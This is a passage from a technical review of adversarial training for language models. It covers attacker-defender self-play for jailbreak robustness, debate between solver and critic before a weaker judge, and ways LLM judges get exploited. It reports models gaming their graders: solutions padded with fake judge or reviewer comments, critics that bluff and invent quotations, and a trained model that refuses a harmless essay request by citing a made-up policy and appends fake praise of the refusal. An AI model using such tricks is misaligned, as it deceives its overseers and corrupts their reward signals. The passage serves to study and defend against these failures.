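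However, without the private reasoning or helpful examples, Llama answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned first.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

According to the appendix in Liu and colleagues' paper, an attacker rewrote requests only in the versions where the defender wasn't trained alone. The defender trained alone therefore apparently saw only plain requests, although the paper describes it as facing a fixed set of attacks. Self-RedTeam also generated 50% more training examples. Its advantage could come from the rewritten requests or the extra examples, whether or not the attacker was improving.

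Paulus and colleagues ran a better comparison with AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models. They separated them partly because the two roles can interfere with each other when one model plays both. This happened in Self-RedTeam with Llama, which refused to write attacks about 25% of the time, though the Qwen models almost never refused.

In one AdvGame run, the attacker learned to write in the right format but received no reward for a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates against Qwen2.5-7B.

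| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained against the fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained against the learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't require the attacker to get better. A learning attacker still helped, and roughly halved the remaining successes on WildJailbreak.

The evidence is stronger that attackers need a defender that keeps learning. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time. The attacker trained in self-play used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time. Its attacks were about as varied as if it had used 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. As with any fixed test, a tactic that works on a fixed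 defender keeps earning reward.

The paper's main text also reports that self-play attacks were almost three times as surprising to the untrained model as attacks developed against a fixed defender. This appears to be a mistake, because in the appendix the lower figure is for the untrained model's own attacks.

Training against several defenders may add further variety to the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale self-play in which the defender was a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its early experiments used a single defender, and it reports that using several made the attacks more diverse.

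### Conflicting reports of instability

Paulus and colleagues found joint training unstable with GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for other attempts at the same task. Rewards fluctuated, and the defender ended up less safe than with their preferred method, in which a judge picks the better of two replies. On HarmBench, 14.9% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained with GRPO, compared with 4.7% against the one trained with their preferred method.

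Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's AI Red Team, got GRPO to work with three additions:

- The attacker trains alone before joint training starts.
- The attacker and defender take turns, with 10 updates each.
- Each kind of reward is rescaled separately before being added to the others, so that a reward with little variation still counts.

They then removed these additions one at a time. Every version was stable, in the sense that the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, but the defenders were less safe. Without the attacker's early training, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 5.4 to 16.9 points. These figures are rough because each version had only three runs.

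The additions therefore improved safety but don't explain why the earlier experiments were unstable. One possible cause is the judge, which scored each reply separately in Paulus and colleagues' GRPO version. When they gave their preferred method a judge of this kind, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% even though the reward curves looked better, which they interpret as reward hacking. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also scored replies separately, using GPT-4.1 and a detailed rubric, so separate scoring can't be the whole explanation. The groups also assessed stability differently, since Paulus and colleagues looked at swings in reward rather than only at helpfulness.

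Training the attacker first makes sense because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a defender that starts level with the attacker soon dominates and then has little left to learn from.

A stronger attacker also produced a safer defender, but one that answered fewer harmless requests. When the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, and the share of harmless requests the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

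### Robustness to other attackers

The safety tests above use fixed lists of requests. Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attack methods that adapt to their target. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Self-RedTeam training cut the success rates of the two single-message methods from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third, which works over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its protection seems to extend to other single-message attacks but much less to attacks spread over a conversation.

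AdvGame has a similar limit. Its defender reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable attacks from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of a third method, which uses the model's internals to produce unreadable text, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly higher than the 23.4% it achieved against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable attacks.

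Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender also did relatively badly on DAN, where 24.0% of attacks still succeeded. They suspect this is because their attackers were too repetitive. When they trained attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1 and measured the variety of the attacks, nearly all took the same general approach. Two methods for keeping the attacker's output more random did little to change this.

None of these tests involves training a new attacker at length against the finished defender, as researchers did with KataGo. The defenders could therefore be much more exploitable than the reported success rates suggest.

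### When the classifier is wrong

If the classifier labels a harmful reply as safe, the defender earns reward for that reply and the attacker loses reward for eliciting it. Training then steers the attacker away from the kinds of harmful replies the classifier misses, so the attacker is unlikely to expose these errors.

The refusal term can also be undermined when the classifier labels a harmful request as harmless. With both terms at 1, a refusal then earns +1 for safety and −1 for refusing, while a harmful answer earns −1 for harm and +1 for answering. Both total zero, so the defender has no reason to refuse. If the refusal term were larger than the harm term, the harmful answer would earn more. The intent term discourages the attacker from creating such cases by reducing its reward for them, but doesn't rule them out.

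A defender can also exploit the scorer directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if it replies to an English request mostly in another alphabet, because such replies could fool their judge.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from exploiting WildGuard. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard, the model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence against overfitting to one classifier, though the two classifiers could share blind spots. The paper also cites tests such as DAN that come with their own labels. Those labels identify which requests are harmful, but something still has to judge the replies.

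Paulus and colleagues retested a 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model with GPT-4o as the judge. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 31.6% to 16.8%, close to the fall from 27.8% to 16.1% that Liu and colleagues report. On DAN it stayed at 36.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two groups may have tested different versions of the model, but the DAN result needs checking.

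Different judges also make it hard to compare methods. Before any adversarial training, Qwen2.5-7B has a HarmBench attack success rate of 18.8% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper and 31.6% in Paulus and colleagues'. Bullwinkel and colleagues still compare their defender with AdvGame using the figures Paulus and colleagues published. Both defenders have an attack success rate of 4.7%, but that doesn't show they are equally safe.

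## Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, one agent answers a question, and a second agent earns reward by persuading a judge that the answer is wrong. The second agent therefore gains by pointing out the error whenever the judge is about to accept a wrong answer, whereas the attacker in safety training has no reason to expose the classifier's mistakes. Researchers hope that this incentive could let a judge help train a model more capable than the judge itself.

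### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but can check how long the service takes.

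The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting problem shows how this could work even when the judge can't check the answer directly. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below one million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check for primality.

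Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present the result as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes even on small steps.

Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw six pixels of each image, and letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters could only reveal real pixels, whereas a debater using words can make things up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon raised this concern, questioning whether people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

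### Why the debate happens during training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They point out that after training, the agents can stop after their opening answers instead of holding a full debate each time a user asks a question. This is possible because the opponent has already influenced which answers earned reward during training.

Success therefore depends on whether the judge's verdicts, over many thousands of debates, push the solver towards right answers. Earlier training experiments couldn't test this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters argued about a passage the judge couldn't see, and each had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. An experiment like this can show that the judge gets more accurate, but not that a solver learns to give better answers.

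### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tests debate as a training method on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. The solver, Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic, Bob, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right.

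One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both Alice and Bob, and training in either role updates the same weights. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen and votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward, r, is Alice's share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Neither reward depends on the true answer, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

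Before training, the solver got slightly fewer of the held-out problems right than the judge, which solved 66.7% of them. The solver soon overtook the judge, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, there was no Bob and the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the other, a program checked Alice's final answer against the true one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

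| Source of Alice's reward | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 |
| Judge, after a debate with Bob | 4 | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.7730 |

The paper summarises this by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

Debate added 2.1 percentage points out of a possible 4.7, or 45%. That is small compared with the gain from training with the judge alone, which had already raised accuracy by about 6 points at its peak. The 45% is imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and one point lower would have made it 57%. The paper puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident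 because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

More importantly, accuracy with the judge alone fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its peak for many more training steps. Kenton and colleagues found each run's peak by checking Alice's answers against the true ones. A team working on tasks without known answers couldn't do this, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

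Slower training could explain part of this difference. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so Alice may have had less time to learn to fool the judge. But slowing down the judge-only run would presumably not have changed its peak, and the debate runs reached a higher one.

### How the judge failed without Bob

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

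MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. This invented example shows why the researchers didn't just use the judge's accuracy. In both rows, Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
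|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late in training | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

By the second row, the judge accepts nearly every answer. It is still right 72% of the time because most answers are right, but it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Alice's reward has gone up by a third with no improvement in the answers.

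In the judge-only runs, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. Alice learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare that the problem was flawed. The most common trick was to include fake comments from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't part of these runs. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated Alice's steps.

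In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. But letter 9 might already be typed or might arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. Alice's solution didn't address these cases but included imaginary reviews that found no errors, and the judge accepted it.

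Tricks that fool the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematics does. The model scored much higher on its training problems than on held-out ones when the reward came from true answers, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that whatever fools the judge on one problem will fool it on most others, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Checking that the reward holds up on new problems therefore doesn't protect against this kind of gaming.

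Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice stopped using most of these tricks, but still took the shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

### Bob learned to game the judge too

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to favour longer text, and Bob was soon winning on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, adds that accuracy collapsed. With an opponent added, the judge had gone from accepting too much to rejecting too much.

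Bob has a built-in advantage in this game because he sees Alice's solution before writing anything and can tailor his attack to it, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack he might make.

The researchers restored the balance by limiting how much Bob could write. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. Alice's solution had no limit, and neither did Bob's private reasoning, which the judge never sees. Results were similar at all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Alice still stayed accurate at that limit.

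A good critique can fit in 100 words. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave the value at the edge of a range. Bob pointed out that the expression could not reach that value, because the equation had only one real solution there when it needed three. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against Alice. But an error buried in a long argument could take more than 100 words to explain, and the judge might then accept a wrong answer because of the limit. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a real drawback. They also think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players in some way.

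Even with the limit, Bob did not stay honest. Bob's usual instructions were to tell the judge when Alice's solution was correct, and early in training Bob often did. By the end Bob rarely did, because Bob got no reward for persuading the judge that Alice was right. Instead, Bob pointed to steps Alice had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Different instructions, which asked for the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

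Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object to a dishonest Bob in principle. They compare him to a determined defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, though Bob's job is closer to a prosecutor's. They were less happy with the transcripts, in which Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

### Did the two sides keep improving?

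Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to see how long each player kept improving. They matched Alice from one point in training against versions of Bob from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later, and did the same for Bob.

Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. After that neither side improved consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies. Alice's accuracy, the outside measure, levelled off at about the same point, which is consistent with these cross-play results.

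That agreement is important because cross-play is weaker evidence here than in Go. A judge decides these matches, rather than the rules of a game, so an Alice that had only become more persuasive would also win more of them. Cross-play would also miss a weakness that every version of Bob overlooks, as versions of KataGo all overlooked the ring attack. Finding such a weakness would take a new critic trained for a long time against the finished Alice, and the paper doesn't report one.

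### A weaker judge and a second turn for Alice

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve hardly any problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. They compared training with no critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the weaker judge very quickly. A critique helped, and a rebuttal helped more, bringing Alice's accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs, probably because a single critique already kept that judge's verdicts stable.

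Bob bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Alice responded in her rebuttals with capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, whereas Bob easily swayed it when it saw only his critique. This may be because a false quotation is easy to expose when someone can point it out.

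### When the instructions ask for wrong answers

In another test, Alice's instructions were to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with and without Bob. Alice came to ignore the instructions and solve the problems, presumably because a right answer was an easier way to win votes.

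In some runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also instructed Bob to defend Alice's wrong answers and attack her right ones. Only the first instruction conflicts with Bob's reward, because Bob loses votes by helping a wrong answer pass but can win them by inventing a flaw in a right one. Training should therefore remove the first habit and leave the second. Consistent with this, Bob kept inventing errors until the end of training. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as when neither player had misleading instructions.

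The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently.

### Alternatives that did worse

Kenton and colleagues tried several other ways to make the judge harder to fool.

Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and asking for the better one made things worse. The judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, and Alice learned to exploit them faster than in the ordinary judge-only runs. Making Alice write in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time, led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

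Allowing draws in the debate, or using a critic that never trained, didn't help either. The results were similar to or worse than having no critic. The researchers conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

That conclusion is tentative because the runs were preliminary and other evidence conflicts with it. Kenton and colleagues themselves cite an experiment that imitated training by generating many outputs and selecting the winning ones. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In safety training, a fixed attacker also produced most of the improvement in the defender.

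To find out why Bob stopped improving so early, they also froze Alice and trained Bob in two ways, both using the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The underlying model could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones, but had trouble getting the judge to agree.

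The researchers suggest that the judge may be too stubborn or its votes too noisy. The rule for deciding the winner may also be part of the problem. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a gap in her reasoning doesn't prove it wrong, because flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer. To be certain, the judge would have to solve the problem itself. In the prime-counting example, by contrast, finding the false step is enough to settle the question.

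### A second experiment, in which the judge got worse

A smaller study from 2026 had a similar design but a different result. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The critic spoke once in one version, while in the other the solver could reply before the critic made a final statement.

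The critic learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it often began by agreeing with the solution and then denounced it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

Despite this, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems kept rising. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy was between the results of judge-only training and training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, all the methods gave similar results. That judge was nearly perfect at the start, which left little for a critic to add. Like the Llama judge, it began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

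These results come from a single random seed, so the differences between methods could partly be luck. The researchers also say they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for judge-only training. Accuracy rose throughout the judge-only runs as well, rather than collapsing as it did at DeepMind, so these results can't show whether debate prevents a collapse.

Kenton and colleagues say a key difference between the two setups is that the other team's dataset was easier. Before training, the Qwen model could solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. They suspect this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made the task artificially harder. Kenton and colleagues' own solver still had a lot to learn about mathematics and criticism.

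The easier dataset could well explain part of the difference in results. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so bluffing is often the only way to win. Some of the solver's improvement may also have come from learning to fit its reasoning into the limited space. But nobody has run the same setup on both datasets. The length of the critiques could also explain some of the difference. The Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, while DeepMind's Bob had at most 150. When Bob had no limit, it gamed the judge as well.

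The smaller study attributes its result to two features of the game: the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. DeepMind's debates with a single critique share both features, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, though they probably make this kind of gaming more likely.

### How a solver can improve while its critic cheats

A solver learns from differences in reward between its own attempts. If an unfair critic takes the same number of votes from every attempt, the better attempts still score higher. In this invented example, Alice makes two attempts at one problem and the judge votes eight times on each. The right answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the two attempts.

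| | Votes for a right answer, plainly written | Votes for a wrong answer, confidently written | Advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.125 |
| Critic finds real errors | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | +0.25 |
| Critic attacks everything | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | +0.125 |
| Critic wins every vote | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Without a critic, training pushes Alice towards the confident wrong answer. An honest critic reverses this. The critic that attacks everything makes the judge reject a right answer five times out of eight, but the right answer still gets more votes than the wrong one. Training therefore still pushes Alice towards the right answer, though less strongly than with an honest critic.

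This probably explains how the Qwen solver kept improving, since that study calculated advantages in much the same way, by comparing attempts at the same problem. It also fits the DeepMind runs in which Bob had misleading instructions. In those runs, the judge got worse but Alice did about as well as before.

In the last row the critic wins every vote, so Alice has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's runs without a length limit may have come close to this, since Bob won on almost every problem. A critic could do more damage if its tricks worked better against right answers than against wrong ones, because training would then favour wrong answers.

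MCC can therefore fall because either the solver or the critic is fooling the judge. The solver's own answers are likely to get worse if the solver is doing it, but may not if the critic is. The only way to find out is to measure the solver's accuracy separately.

### Debate without training

A critic is useful at the start of training only if it notices errors that the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when critics do this on programming and logic problems, without any training. The critic was free to agree with the solver, so there was no reward for bluffing.

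The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as solver and critic and a weaker one as judge. In three pairs, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts compared with giving it only the solver's output, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no difference. The critics in the successful pairs were better than the judges at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it.

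Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison is easy enough to make before a training run. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the benefit DeepMind found with its weakened judge, because Elasky's critics had never been trained to mislead and so left less for a rebuttal to correct.

### What remains after Bob is gone

Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only Alice's first answer when the model is deployed. No user would read Bob's critiques, so the researchers mostly don't mind what Bob writes as long as Alice's answers are correct and well-behaved.

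Bob and Alice are the same model, so throwing away the critiques doesn't undo the effects of training that rewarded bluffing and invented errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see the main purpose of debate as preventing misaligned behaviour that grows out of mistakes in the reward. For example, a coding model might learn to tamper with its tests and then become less trustworthy in general. If bad habits can spread this way, Bob's could too. The published results can't rule this out because they measure whether Alice's answers are right, not whether the model has become less honest elsewhere.

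Training Bob as a separate model would avoid most of this risk but require twice the memory for weights. It would also let researchers test for the risk directly by training one Alice that shares weights with Bob and another that doesn't, then comparing how honest the two are on tasks unrelated to debate.

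## Judges and rubrics that are attacked during training

The opponent in a debate is meant to protect the judge, but it learned to exploit the judge too. Another approach is to change how the judge grades. The judge can work out its own answer before seeing any others, check one specific claim at a time, or follow a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) that an adversary has already tried to exploit.

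### A hidden answer key

A judge that doesn't have the right answer may accept whatever looks right. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a single-author preprint, measures how far training can exploit this. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and then judged them. Training pushed it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds of this.

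Zhou then checked the model's answers on separate test problems against the official solutions, a comparison Zhou calls a hidden-anchor audit. The judge had no access to these solutions and the reward did not use them, so the audit is a held-out measure. Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it works them out properly. The restriction was deliberate, since a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to pass off as correct. Zhou expresses this as a limit on the gap between the pass rate and accuracy:

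gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m ≤ 1 − a

Here a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers it rejects. At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can't exceed 0.80. The measured gap was 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, about 93% of the maximum.

The bound holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Zhou's table calculates the limit from accuracy before training, so the gap could exceed the listed limit if training made the answers worse. The size of the gap relative to the limit is more useful than the bound itself. When the model reasoned first, its accuracy was 84%, and the gap was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. There was no gap on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 89%.

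The judge's reward seems to have caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded matches with the official solutions instead, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The wrong answers the judge accepted were neatly laid out but had arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter than before, so a length penalty wouldn't have helped.

Chance also affects the outcome. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no gain in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

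### Why a panel of judges failed

Zhou gave the same answers to judges not used in training. If the model had only learned the quirks of one judge, these other judges should have caught its mistakes.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
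| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible-looking answer, the panel is too, under any sensible voting rule.

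The figures in the table suggest that the judges already shared many mistakes before training. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after. The actual panel accepted 44% and 55%. Training mainly produced answers that each judge was more likely to accept.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward made things worse. By the end of training, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, and Qwen3-14B, a judge Zhou did not use in the reward, accepted 85%.

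### Answering before judging

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer it was judging throughout.

Suppose the right answer is 18 and the solver gives 24. A judge that reads a tidy calculation ending in 24 may well accept it, but one that has already written 18 has to reject it. A judge that solves the problem first can accept 24 only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Unlike the first bound, this one can fail, and the 71.9% shows that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently when Zhou merely told it to.

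The 1.2% comes from a subset of 128 problems and amounts to about one wrong answer. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the solver's answer, gave similar rates on all 1,319 test problems and still accepted 97% of right answers.

Part of the improvement might come from extra reasoning. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens, while in the Gemma experiments the judge that solved problems unseen could use up to 2,048 tokens and reason privately. If the answer-first judge also had a higher token limit, the order of the steps may matter less than it appears.

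When Zhou used the stricter version as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented gaming, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. The training may have been too short to produce much gain, since even rewarding the official answers added only 3 points.

The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, without any training. Judges chose among 16 programs written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and hidden tests showed which programs worked. The table gives the gap between how often each judge accepted its own choice and how often that choice passed the tests.

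| Judge size (parameters) | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 14 billion | – | 0.23 |

The smallest judge did slightly worse when it committed to a solution first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Even the larger judges remained too generous.

Having the judge answer first is therefore least useful on problems that the solver can do and the judge can't, because the judge would reject right answers. Those are also the problems where developers most need a protected judge. If the solver and judge make the same mistake, the judge would reward it, much as self-consistency rewards do. The method also requires answers short enough to compare with the judge's own, which rules out essays and most advice.

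### Judges that reason at length

For requests with no single right answer, a natural remedy is to let the judge think for longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by treating the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to imitate these scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then supplied the reward for training other models. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models' answers.

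Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models trained with them eventually got near-maximum scores from them but scored worse when gpt-oss-120b was the judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the largest judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request didn't prevent it either.

The results with reasoning judges looked much better. These judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and gpt-oss-120b gave increasingly high scores to the models trained with them. The scores rose slowly at first, then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

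The researchers then read about 100 outputs from a trained Llama-3.1-8B model and found that it consistently used the same strategy. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the model refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing pairs of answers. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current judges might notice such a blatant trick. However, gpt-oss-120b missed it even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

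Zhou's audit detected gaming because it checked answers against an answer key. Here the outside measure was another language model with the same weakness, so higher scores from it looked like greater ability. Testing the judges before training wouldn't have given a warning either. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the models trained with it scored much lower when gpt-oss-120b graded them.

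### Critics that must name a real fault

In debate, a critic can earn as much from an invented fault as from a real one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, remove that incentive by having something other than the judge's opinion settle each criticism. RLAC stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, and it works as follows:

1. A generator writes several answers to a request, such as a short biography.
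2. For each answer, a critic names one thing that is probably wrong. For a biography this is a factual claim, and for a program it is a test case the program might fail.
3. An external validator checks only that point.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

Both models then update. The design treats an answer as fully correct only if it passes every possible check. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a passes check c and 0 if it fails. The answer is correct if the smallest value of R(a, c) over all checks is 1. The critic tries to find a check with the smallest value so that the validator doesn't have to run them all.

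The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, tested on 50 people who weren't in the training data.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
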